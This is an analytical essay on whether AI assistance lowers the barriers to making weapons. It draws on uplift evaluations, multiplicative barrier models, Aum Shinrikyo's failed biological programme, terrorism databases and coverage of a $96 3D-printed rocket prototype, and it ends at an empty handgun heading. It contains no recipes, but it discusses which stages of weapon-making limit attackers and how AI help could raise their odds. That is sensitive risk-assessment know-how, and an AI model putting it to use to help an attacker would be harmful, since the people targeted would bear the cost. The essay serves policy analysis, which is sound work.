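# AI assistance, the cost of making weapons, and the claim that cheap improvised weapons are already within reach

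## What it takes to make a weapon, and how AI's help is measured

Governments, AI companies and security researchers have spent several years studying whether AI systems make weapons easier to build. In 2023 a US executive order required the Secretary of Defense to study how AI could raise the risk of biological attack, and several AI developers now test their models for that risk. In public debate, people often conflate two claims. The first is that AI tools reduce the skill and money a person needs to make a biological, chemical or conventional weapon. The second is that anyone can already make such a weapon, and people usually support this with an online story about somebody who built one at home for very little money.

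The more truth there is in the claim that cheap improvised weapons are already within reach, the weaker the claim that AI makes weapons much easier to build. This is easy to miss because both claims are alarming. If any motivated person can already make a given weapon cheaply with a search engine and some tools, a chatbot has little to add. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI models that anyone can download, and holds that a model adds minimal risk where it only reproduces capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. Conversely, anyone who thinks AI has transformed weapon-making has to think that weapon-making was hard before.

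The claims can still both be true if they concern different weapons or different obstacles. A weapon can also be cheap but hard to make. If a trained engineer builds a working device from inexpensive parts, that is evidence that money is not a major obstacle for trained engineers. It doesn't show whether someone who lacks the skill to design the device could make one, and AI may help exactly those people. The claims therefore have to be assessed separately for each weapon and each kind of maker.

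### The weapons and the barriers

A biological weapon spreads disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. It usually has two parts, an agent and a means of delivering it, according to *What are Biological Weapons?* from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. A chemical weapon causes intentional death or harm through a chemical's toxic properties, according to *Our Work* from the OPCW, which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The same chemical may be an industrial product or a weapon, depending on what its owner means to do with it, according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* Conventional weapons are guns, explosives, missiles and the drones that carry them. They harm by impact, blast or fire, without toxic, infectious or nuclear material.

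People who want to make a weapon face much the same obstacles whatever the weapon is. Nearly everyone lacks the intent. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes that fewer than one in a million of the people able to engineer a virus alone and start an epidemic would try in a given year. Those who do try need the kind of knowledge one can get by reading, materials and equipment, and money to pay for it all. The law restricts some of the materials and equipment, and suppliers sell some only to customers they have checked. Time is a barrier because people give up. Drawing on terrorist case studies and a survey of experts, Righetti estimates that of attackers who put in a month of effort, about a third would last three months and 8% a year. Makers must also avoid detection, which is harder in long projects because police and neighbours have more chances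 to notice. Delivery, which means getting the finished weapon to do harm where its maker wants, is a separate task from making it.

The remaining barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. A cook can read that dough should be elastic without knowing how elastic dough feels. Much of the disagreement about AI is about this barrier. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette, and Sandbrink thought AI-based laboratory assistants might leave it largely unaffected. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that practitioners could put into words but seldom write down. "Communal" tacit knowledge comes from combining the expertise of several specialists. An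 assistant that is trained on many fields and answers follow-up questions could plausibly supply the unwritten adjustments and the missing specialists' expertise, though it cannot do the physical work.

By early 2026 this had partly happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that general-purpose AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. It also reported that some experts think developing a biological or chemical weapon is "somewhat easier" with access to these systems than with internet access alone.

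Some steps in making and using a weapon are much harder than others. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) divided a biological attack into six steps, from forming the intent to releasing the agent, and rated each for time, cost, knowledge, resources and safeguards. It rated the early steps of planning and finding data low on nearly every factor, making and testing the pathogen high on every factor, and release high on most. These ratings were illustrative judgements and were not based on measurements. If they are roughly right, help with planning is much less useful to an attacker than equal help in the laboratory.

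### Uplift, and compared with what

Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much more a person can do with AI than with other available means. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to public tools alone, which in its experiment meant the internet through a traditional search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The *counterfactual baseline* is what the person could have done without AI. Without that baseline, a chatbot's correct answer to a dangerous question shows little beyond the chatbot's ability to answer it, because the person might have found the same answer in a library.

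The word has looser uses. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has rarely used it, and only for changes in performance from one model version to the next, while the research institute RAND has used it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. A given user might get nothing out of a better model, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish three scores side by side: the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with the AI.

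Developers also disagree about the baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the big companies' safety policies. OpenAI's policy compares a novice's weapon-making ability with what the tools of 2021 allowed, while Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that policymakers compare AI with earlier technologies such as search engines. Some organisations compare a model with their own previous one, or with competitors' models, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they share no baseline.

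Comparing each new model only with the one before it can hide a large total increase in users' chances of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model makes its users 20% more likely to succeed than the previous one did. After ten releases, success is about six times as likely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against this sort of gradual increase, above all for open-weight models, whose trained parameters people can download and run without the developer's supervision, and which the developer cannot effectively withdraw. The same problem affects the claim that weapons are already within reach. If "already" includes what people can do with last year's chatbots, then the supposed baseline without AI includes some of AI's help.

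Even with an agreed baseline, the same uplift can sound very different depending on whether it is given in percentage points or as a ratio. Righetti's model includes a scenario in which AI coaching raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could complete a difficult laboratory task from about 1% to about 11%. That is a rise of ten percentage points, or an elevenfold increase. If a specialist's chance of success rises from 50% to 60%, that is also ten points, but an increase of one fifth.

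The worry about graduates is that AI may let more people do what a few can already do, and the worry about specialists is that it may let them do what nobody could do before. Sandbrink linked the first worry mainly to language models. He linked the second to biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data that help to design proteins and other biological agents. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's policy has a lower threshold for a model that helps novices create known threats and an upper one that covers helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

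Novice uplift gets so much attention because there are so many novices. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for such a project, compared with some 20 million with a science or engineering bachelor's degree. Expert uplift concerns fewer people, but they are much closer to succeeding. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that governments may gain little in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff and advanced facilities. Lone actors gain information and troubleshooting help but still have to do the physical work.

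### A worked example

An invented example makes it easier to see how help with one barrier feeds through to the result. The numbers describe no real weapon. Suppose that a project has four stages, that the maker must get through all of them, and that they are independent, so that success at one does not change the odds at another. Call the stages information, practical skill, materials and delivery, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The chance of getting through all four is

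0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012,

or about one in 83. Now give the maker an AI system that supplies perfect information, so that the first stage cannot fail:

1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024.

The best possible help at that stage doubles the chance of success, to about one in 42. In general, if the overall chance of success P is the product of the chances at each stage, raising one stage's chance from p to 1 multiplies P by 1/p. Partial help, which raises p to some q below 1, multiplies P by only q/p, so help with a single stage can never multiply the overall chance by more than 1/p.

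| Barrier removed | Overall chance | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.012 | 1 |
| Information (0.5) | 0.024 | 2 |
| Delivery (0.4) | 0.030 | 2.5 |
| Materials (0.3) | 0.040 | 3.3 |
| Practical skill (0.2) | 0.060 | 5 |
| Information and practical skill | 0.120 | 10 |

Help with the hardest stage raises the overall chance of success the most. *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper on biological risk in the journal *Health Security*, reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model: when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on people. Anterola and colleagues conclude that very large uplift in the informational stages may do little to the overall chance while the physical stages stay hard. They find this reassuring only for now, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are already lowering some of the physical and practical barriers.

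The claim that a weapon is trivially easy to make implies that AI can hardly raise anyone's chance of making it. Even removing every barrier would only raise the chance of success from P to 1, so no help can multiply it by more than 1/P. If a determined beginner can already make some weapon nine times out of ten, AI can raise that chance by at most about 11%. If the beginner succeeds 12 times in a thousand, AI could multiply the chance by up to about 83.

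Small improvements in several places can add up, however. If AI multiplies each of the four chances by 1.5, they become 0.75, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6. Every barrier remains, and seven people in ten still fail for lack of practical skill. But the overall chance is now 0.061, slightly more than if AI had removed the skill barrier and left the rest alone. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed described biological attack this way. They knew of no single step that blocks every attempt, and they expected the effects of losing several barriers to multiply.

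Real stages differ from the example in two ways. A person with good laboratory skills is likely to do well at more than one stage, so the chances of success are correlated. Some stages can also be passed in more than one way. If a maker finds a second, independent way past the materials stage, with the same 0.3 chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and the overall chance rises from 0.012 to 0.0204. The maker has gained only information, but it improves the odds at a stage that seemed to depend on supplies. Anterola and colleagues make the general point that a model with only one route per stage understates an attacker's chances.

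### Cheaper attempts

The calculations so far have covered a single attempt. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a successful attempt. AI can raise expected harm by increasing any of the three.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each with the invented 0.012 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.12 a year, and the chance of at least one is 11%. Now suppose AI cuts the money or time each attempt takes to a quarter, without changing the odds. If the same resources then support forty attempts, expected successes rise to 0.48 a year and the chance of at least one rises to 38%. Expected harm quadruples, although a test of any individual attacker would find no improvement in the odds. The additional attackers might well be less able than the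 people who would have tried anyway, but even if they halve the average chance to 0.006, forty attempts do twice the expected harm of the original ten.

Just believing that something is achievable could have some of this effect. Sandbrink pointed out that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat *seem* more achievable, more people may try it, and one of them may succeed. A popular video about a cheap homemade weapon would presumably have the same effect, whether or not the weapon works.

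People who want to do harm can, however, choose among methods. Righetti suggests that many potential attackers would soon abandon a biological project, plausibly because easier means exist, such as conventional explosives. Where cheap conventional weapons are within reach, they may draw people away from the methods AI would have helped with most. How these effects balance is a matter of judgement. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which considers how wars outside the great powers could feed catastrophic terrorism, rates AI-assisted planning as likely to raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. It rates an increase in severity as only a "realistic possibility".

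### What each kind of evidence can measure

History is the natural source for a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses past frequencies and case studies to estimate the risk without language models before adding them. The record is long for improvised conventional weapons, but Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate of success for sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero. With almost no successes to count, analysts have to look to the failures of past weapons programmes for clues to the barriers. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) added that noisy biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make a credible baseline hard to set. An online demonstration of a homemade weapon is weaker evidence than a historical record, because at best it shows that one builder, with whatever skills that builder had, got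 something to work once.

Randomised controlled trials come closest to measuring uplift. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. If the comparison group does not use a chatbot too, any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the AI. When the work takes place in a real laboratory, as in a trial with 153 volunteers, the result reflects practical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls gains in practical skill "real uplift", to distinguish them from gains in knowledge. The results are narrow because each trial tests particular people doing harmless stand-in tasks with particular models, which newer ones soon replace.

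Other experiments test only written plans. Gupta and colleagues had people with a little scientific training write attack plans with and without a model. Specialists then graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which had been written with the model's help. This measures how good specialists think a plan is, but it doesn't test the later stages of the chain. Written tests usually leave out the human user and score the AI's own answers. Some still try to measure tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting that only people who had tried the procedure should be able to answer. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner could get it out of the model and act on it.

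In covert tests, investigators pose as attackers and record what a chatbot gives them. These tests measure safeguards, meaning the training, filters and access rules that should stop a system from helping, and the content that gets past them. Reports from police, courts and conflict zones, unlike experiments, cover people with real intent, but they seldom show whether those people would have managed without AI. Forecasts are the main way to quantify future attempts and their consequences, which no trial can observe, but they are only as good as the forecasters' judgement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different designs. A doubled test score, for example, does not measure the same thing as a doubled success rate in a laboratory.

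## What improvised weapons cost and achieved before AI

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside any government and also made chemical weapons. Any claim that AI has lowered the cost of such weapons has to start from what such groups managed without AI. Aum is a demanding test case because it was rich, well staffed and, for years, almost undisturbed.

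### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and one of its leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how Asahara's prophecies of an apocalypse turned into plans to start one after the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Much of what outsiders know about the weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, which draws on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row.

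The cult's biological work began in 1990, stopped late that year and resumed in 1992. Its head had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Bleek says only that the cult was willing to spend "millions of dollars" on its unconventional weapons. Members sprayed what they had made from trucks and from the roof of one of the cult's buildings. Some birds and pets may have died, but there are no known human casualties, even among members who accidentally exposed themselves. The authorities didn't notice the 1990 releases. In 1993 neighbours complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

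Aum most likely failed because it never had a dangerous agent to spray. Bleek thinks so, and Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, is sure of it. But Bleek also calls the failure overdetermined, because even with the right agent, the cult would probably have failed to grow it, and if it had grown it, would probably have failed to spread it. Aum had a low chance of success at several stages, so fixing any one of them would have changed little.

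The chemical programme did kill people. In June 1994 cult members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto. Seven people died soon afterwards, and an eighth died in 2008. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Tucker (2000), in the *Introduction* to *Toxic Terror*, reports a dozen dead and more than a thousand injured. The injury counts presumably differ because the two sources define "injured" differently, since many more people went to hospital than needed to stay there.

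Crime Library's *False Prophet* puts the cost of the cult's sarin plant at $10 million. The figure comes from a true-crime website and is unaudited, but it is at least consistent with the cult's means. The plant was idle during the subway attack because of an accident the summer before, and the cult made the sarin for Tokyo in a hurry because it expected police raids within days. With more time, it might have killed many more people, so the death toll in Tokyo is a poor guide to what $10 million could have bought.

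Scholars who have studied the gap between Aum's resources and its results attribute much of it to the cult itself. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied its chemical and nuclear efforts, name unchecked fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints, and capricious leadership. Bleek reports that members took an interest in plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and bought land in Australia to look for uranium. In autumn 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid to follow and dismantled its weapons facilities. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

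### Bombs, letters and insurgents

A month after the Tokyo attack, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. The bombers had no factory or scientific staff. According to *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion piece on AI and terrorism, they learned what they needed from military training, printed manuals and a novel.

The 2004 Madrid train bombings killed 191 people, about sixteen times as many as the Tokyo subway attack. Stratfor's *Al Qaeda and the Threat of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2004) puts the cost of making the explosives at about $10,000, a thousandth of the reported price of Aum's plant. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the Madrid figure covers only manufacture and excludes the cost of failed bomb plots, whereas Aum's plant was a capital investment that the cult meant to use again. Still, no plausible correction would close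 the gap. Tucker likewise thought that the subway attack probably killed fewer people than a conventional bombing would have.

The US anthrax letters of autumn 2001 are a difficult case because they were cheap, biological and lethal, killing five people. Leitenberg treats it as settled that the sender was a highly trained researcher at the country's leading biodefence laboratory. The FBI reached the same conclusion, but its suspect died in 2008 before trial, so no court has tested the evidence. If the FBI is right, one person achieved what Aum's whole biological programme could not. That person would have had a working laboratory and the agent itself as well as years of specialist practice, so we can't tell from this case how much skill alone would have achieved. *Going Viral*, an article on bioterrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, puts such insiders in a separate category.

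The letters also show that a death toll can be a poor measure of an attack's effect. Thirteen years later, the US federal biodefence budget was nearly eleven times as large, according to Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*.

Insurgents have had good reason to look for something better than homemade explosives, and some have tried. From late 2004, Sunni insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs, and others built leftover chemical shells from the 1980s into roadside bombs. Leitenberg judges that the chemicals contributed little in either case, while the explosives in the roadside bombs were "as effective as always". The Al-Abud network, which he holds responsible for the chlorine bombs, also hired two chemists, one after the other, to make chemical weapons and bought supplies for the work.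 Both chemists were incompetent, and Leitenberg calls the effort a complete failure.

The Islamic State (ISIS) got further, making sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, in 2015. Leitenberg calls this the first successful synthesis of a chemical warfare agent by a terrorist group since Aum made sarin some 22 years earlier. The group had a large income and controlled a major city, where its people could work without interruption. Even so, it produced only a small amount of poor-quality mustard, and Leitenberg found no reported deaths from it.

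### How often, and with what deaths

The standard source for base rates is the Global Terrorism Database, which START, a University of Maryland consortium, compiles from news reports. Most attacks in it involved explosives or firearms. Medical Xpress (2017) reported on a study of attacks between 2002 and 2016, mostly in Western Europe, in which 49% involved explosives, 36% arson and 9.2% firearms. Guns are more common elsewhere. START (2015) found that they were the primary weapon in 37% of attacks outside the United States from 1970 to 2014. Bombs can cause exceptionally high casualties, but START's *Terrorist attacks involving firearms more likely to be lethal* found that a typical firearm attack is more likely to kill somebody.

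Biological attacks have been rare. *Going Viral* counts 38 among more than 200,000 events from 1970 to 2019, or about one in 5,000. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched the same database over the same years and found 33, with 9 deaths and 806 injuries. Of those injured, 751 fell ill in a single case in 1984, when the Rajneesh cult in Oregon contaminated food to keep people from voting in a local election. All the other attacks together injured 55 people.

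A second database covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events by non-state actors. Tin, Cheng and colleagues analysed its records for 1990 to 2020, which contain 565 events:

| Agent | Events | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 7,540 | 2.22 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 | 59 | 0.15 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

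(The rows add up to more than 565 because some events involved several agents.)

The second database's average of 2.22 deaths per chemical event is close to the average for terrorist attacks of all kinds over the past fifty years or so, which is a little over two. But it understates how deadly actual chemical attacks are, because the database includes plots and threats that hurt nobody. The database also records the agent that the perpetrators intended to use, whether or not they ever got it.

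Chemical weapons seem to injure far more people than they kill. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* records 1,123 deaths and 9,061 injuries from 779 attacks. The Tokyo subway attack accounts for about 60% of those injuries and about 1% of the deaths. The deadliest attack in the region, in Urumqi, China, in 2009, killed 184 people.

These records show no steady increase. Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, found 353 chemical incidents. The annual count peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five by 2020 and 2021. Half of the incidents were in South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, so the fall may have more to do with the decline of particular armed groups than with how hard the weapons are to make.

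### What the record leaves out

Most of what is known about Aum's biological programme came out because the cult later attacked the subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. Had it given up in 1993, police might still have the earlier releases on file as unexplained smells. Other groups may have tried, failed and stopped without anyone noticing. Their absence from the record would make attempts look rarer and more successful than they were.

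About 78% of the chemical incidents in Castro-Delgado and colleagues' data count as successful, but they say that failed and undetected incidents are missing. The 78% figure therefore doesn't measure an attacker's odds of success.

START (2020) also describes its figures as conservative for places where independent news reporting is limited, such as Syria and Yemen. According to Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* (2023), the database excludes state terrorism and lawful warfare, so it omits Syria's use of sarin against its own population. The number of biological incidents on record is 33, 38, 107 or 123, depending on the database, the definitions used and who is counting.

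Secrecy can hide plots, but it can also lead people to overestimate them. Leitenberg recalls two US officials who said privately, about ten years before he wrote, that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons. They offered no evidence, and no such groups had emerged since. ISIS and the Syrian government both had reasons to exaggerate ISIS's chemical attacks, and international investigators verified only a handful of the alleged uses of mustard. Accounts of Aum also conflict. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* says the cult produced large amounts of botulinum toxin but made it harmless through poor methods, while Leitenberg insists that the cult could not have made any.

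The number of cases is also small. Aum and al-Qaeda are the two best-documented groups that made a sustained effort to build a biological weapon without an insider, and both failed. If each had had a 78% chance of success, both would still have failed about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, two failures therefore cannot rule out even a success rate that high. The failures are persuasive because they are documented in enough detail to show how many separate things went wrong.

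### Was skill the limit?

An AI system that supplies expertise could matter a great deal if these groups fell short for lack of skill, but it should matter less if they fell short because of weak intent, bad organisation or police attention.

Aum's chemical and biological programmes come close to a controlled comparison, because they shared the same leader, money and inattentive police, and only the chemical one produced a weapon that killed. Erratic leadership therefore can't be the whole explanation for the biological failure. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, who attributed the difference to practical skill: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, whereas trained chemists can follow a recipe. Aum's chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, while its chief biologist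 had trained on viruses and was new to bacteria. Leitenberg reports that the biologist claimed to have mastered one laboratory technique in two weeks, although a postdoctoral researcher elsewhere in Japan had failed at it for six months and had to go abroad for training.

Al-Qaeda gave its biological work to a man with a bachelor's degree whose experience was in routine medical tests, and he achieved nothing. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concluded from Aum's failure that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people had alleged.

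This evidence supports the first reading only for biology, and it is not obvious that a chatbot would have rescued Aum's biological program. The missing skill was largely tacit knowledge, which written advice conveys badly. The cult also ignored information it already had. Its members tested an early product on mice, saw no effect, and sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. An AI adviser could have told them that the product was worthless, but the test had already shown this. A more patient group with the same gaps in expertise might have made much better use of such an adviser, and Bleek warns that future groups may be less inept.

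Policing explains less of Aum's failures than one might expect. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Muir, 1999) describes the subway attack as completely unexpected, although writers had long theorised about such attacks. Aum had years to develop biological weapons, with hardly any interference after 1990, and still failed. Police pressure hindered the chemical work more, because it led the cult to dismantle its facilities and later to rush the subway attack.

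The best explanation for the short list of cases is that few groups wanted these weapons, and better technical help does not change what a group wants. Leitenberg expected Hezbollah and Hamas to avoid them, although both were militarily strong and well organised, and nearly every group in the databases chose bombs, guns or fire instead. Even the Rajneesh cult, which made hundreds of people ill, only wanted to sway a local election, and *Going Viral* cites it as evidence that not every group that uses biological agents wants mass casualties.

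The two readings are therefore mostly about different quantities, the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Lack of intent has kept the number of attempts low, and lack of skill did much to keep the chance of success low among the few groups that seriously attempted biological weapons. If AI raises that chance, the number of successful attacks rises in proportion, but that number is very small to begin with. The exception would be a group like Aum that already has the will and the money and might mainly lack skill.

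Bombs are different because many people have had both the intent and enough skill. Breaking Defense argues that AI could still make a large difference, since incompetence is a major cause of failed attacks. It attributes the much higher death toll in Oklahoma City than in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing to better access to information. But the Boston bombers also had instructions, from an al-Qaeda magazine. The Oklahoma City bombers had military training, which gave them practice as well as information, and the attacks differ in too many ways to separate the effects of the two. The contrast does suggest that a person with experience may get very different results from a person with a recipe, and that some kind of help might narrow the gap. The historical record can't show whether AI can provide that help.

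## Cheap weapons demonstrated online

Outsiders learned about Aum Shinrikyo's hidden work mainly from police, courts and prison interviews, whereas people who post cheap homemade weapons online film what they build and publish the result. Two such demonstrations drew wide coverage in 2026. In March, a student at Los Angeles Valley College published a prototype of a small guided rocket and its launcher, which together contained about $96 of hardware. In October, Cody Wilson, a gun-rights activist in Texas, presented GatGPT, an AI system that helps to design guns, along with a handgun that he called the first made by AI. The rocket is mostly evidence about cost, although some coverage also credited AI, while the handgun is mostly evidence about AI.

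### From proof of concept to missile

The student called the rocket a "proof-of-concept prototype", meaning one built to show that an idea might work, without evidence that it performs reliably. Awesome Capital's *a kid just 3d printed 97 manpad rocket* (2026) quotes that phrase from the project's own page, but its headline calls the project a "manpad rocket" and gives the price as $97 instead of $96. (MANPADS are man-portable air-defence systems, missiles that one person can fire at an aircraft from the shoulder.)

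Other outlets were more careful, to varying degrees. 3D Printing Industry, a trade news site, kept the student's term and said that the $96 was for hardware. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Tech hobbyist makes shoulder-mounted guided missile prototype with $96 in parts*, omitted "proof of concept" but kept "prototype". The Ynetnews headline, *This dirt-cheap 3D-printed missile is raising red flags for security agencies worldwide*, used neither term, though the line underneath included "prototype". The article names no agency or official that raised a red flag.

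No single step here distorts much, but "prototype" suggests an early version of something that works, and "missile" suggests something that can hit what its owner aims at. By the end of its article, Ynetnews is considering what would happen if armed groups could make guided missiles "for the price of a family meal". That scenario assumes everything the student had not yet shown.

The student did show real engineering. According to 3D Printing Industry, the project went through several versions before its moving parts worked consistently, and the student tested the motor on the ground several times before fitting it to the rocket. The electronics reported the rocket's state to a computer. One technically able person built all this with consumer equipment and inexpensive parts, and documented it in public.

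None of this shows that the rocket could hit a target. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter in the thread *$96 3D-printed rocket that recalculates its mid-air trajectory using a $5 sensor* argued that the device couldn't serve for air defence "even conceptually", because missiles of that class typically rely on far more expensive guidance. An anonymous comment is weak evidence about engineering, but the news coverage includes no test results to weigh against it. Neither Ynetnews nor Tom's Hardware reports that the rocket has hit a target, moving or still, or that anyone else has built a working copy. Tom's Hardware says the prototype has "no effectiveness track record".

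### Did AI help?

Ynetnews presents the rocket as an example of cheap production with "consumer-grade technology and artificial intelligence", but doesn't describe the student using AI. The long technical description in 3D Printing Industry doesn't mention AI, and the control software it describes is conventional. In the video, the student credits "modern tools, additive manufacturing [3D printing], consumer electronics" among other things.

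The best evidence of AI use comes from the Hacker News thread. One reader noticed Claude, Anthropic's AI system, in the project's list of contributors and wondered how much it had done. Such a listing usually means that at least one change to the project's files credits the tool. That change could have been a reworded sentence in the documentation or a large part of the software, so nobody outside the project knows how much AI contributed.

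Even a full record of the student's conversations with Claude wouldn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the student would have managed without Claude. The project might have taken a month longer, or the rocket might never have flown, and we can't tell which from one attempt by one student.

### The ratio of 5,000

Ynetnews puts the price of a Stinger, the best-known American shoulder-fired missile, at about $480,000. Tom's Hardware uses that figure to conclude that the $96 prototype is "roughly 5,000 times cheaper to make". The division is correct, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

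The Stinger's figure is the price a government pays for a finished weapon. It covers the factory, testing, quality control and the manufacturer's profit, and the buyer expects the missile to work after years in storage. The $96 is the cost of the parts in one prototype. It leaves out the printer, the tools, the earlier versions and, above all, the student's time. If the project took 500 hours and each hour was worth $20, both invented numbers, the first rocket would have cost $10,096, and the ratio would fall from 5,000 to about 48.

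The student has already done the design work and published it, so the next builder doesn't have to repeat it. But a newcomer might still spend many hours learning to build and test the device, because much of what the student learned from several failed versions is tacit knowledge that the published documents don't convey. The true cost of a copy is therefore above $96 once that labor is included, and nobody has measured it.

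The ratio also depends on what the prototype is compared with. Ynetnews itself gives a price of $20,000 to $100,000 for an interceptor for Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, which would make the prototype about 200 to 1,000 times cheaper. One of Tom's Hardware's readers called the device "a model rocket with guidance", and $96 might not be cheap compared with the price of a hobby rocket. Choosing the Stinger as the comparison assumes that the prototype is a kind of missile, which is disputed.

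### Cost per successful use

Better accounting would still leave the main problem, which is that people buy a weapon for what it does. The relevant figure is the cost per successful use: the total cost divided by the chance of success. To see why, suppose that each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. Somebody who makes *n* attempts pays *nc* and can expect *np* successes, so each success costs

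*nc* / *np* = *c* / *p*.

At $96 an attempt, and with invented chances of success, the results look like this:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|
| Certain | $96 |
| 1 in 10 | $960 |
| 1 in 100 | $9,600 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $480,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $9.6 million |
| None | No sum is enough |

The headlines in effect use the first row. Nobody knows which row is correct, so nobody can compute the rocket's cost per successful use. There is no basis yet for claiming that the rocket is 5,000 times cheaper than a Stinger by that measure.

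The best argument for taking the rocket seriously is that a weapon that rarely works can still be good value if it is cheap enough. By the same arithmetic, if a Stinger hit its target every time, a $96 device would be equally cost-effective if it succeeded once in 5,000 attempts. If the Stinger hit half the time, one success in 10,000 would be enough. This matters to armies that can afford thousands of attempts, and it is part of why cheap military drones have become so important.

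The rocket's chance of success could be lower than one in 5,000, though. A design that cannot do the job has no chance at all, and making more copies doesn't help, because every copy has the same flaw. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that a device cannot do its task and thinks there is a 1% chance that it works half the time. The average chance of success is then 0.5%, and the formula gives $96 / 0.005 = $19,200 per success. That average is correct, but a buyer who spends $19,200 on 200 copies would get no successes in 99 cases out of 100 and about a hundred in the remaining case.

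A lone attacker also differs from an army, which can make enough attempts for its average success rate to matter. A lone attacker who fails may lose patience or attract the police long before then, so the chance that the first serious attempt works matters far more than the price of the parts.

The $96 figure shows only that the price of parts did not stop this student from building a prototype. Price seldom stopped the groups in the historical record. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had far more money than it needed and still failed to make a biological weapon. Cheap parts therefore remove an obstacle that may have stopped few people.

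### A handgun with an AI designer

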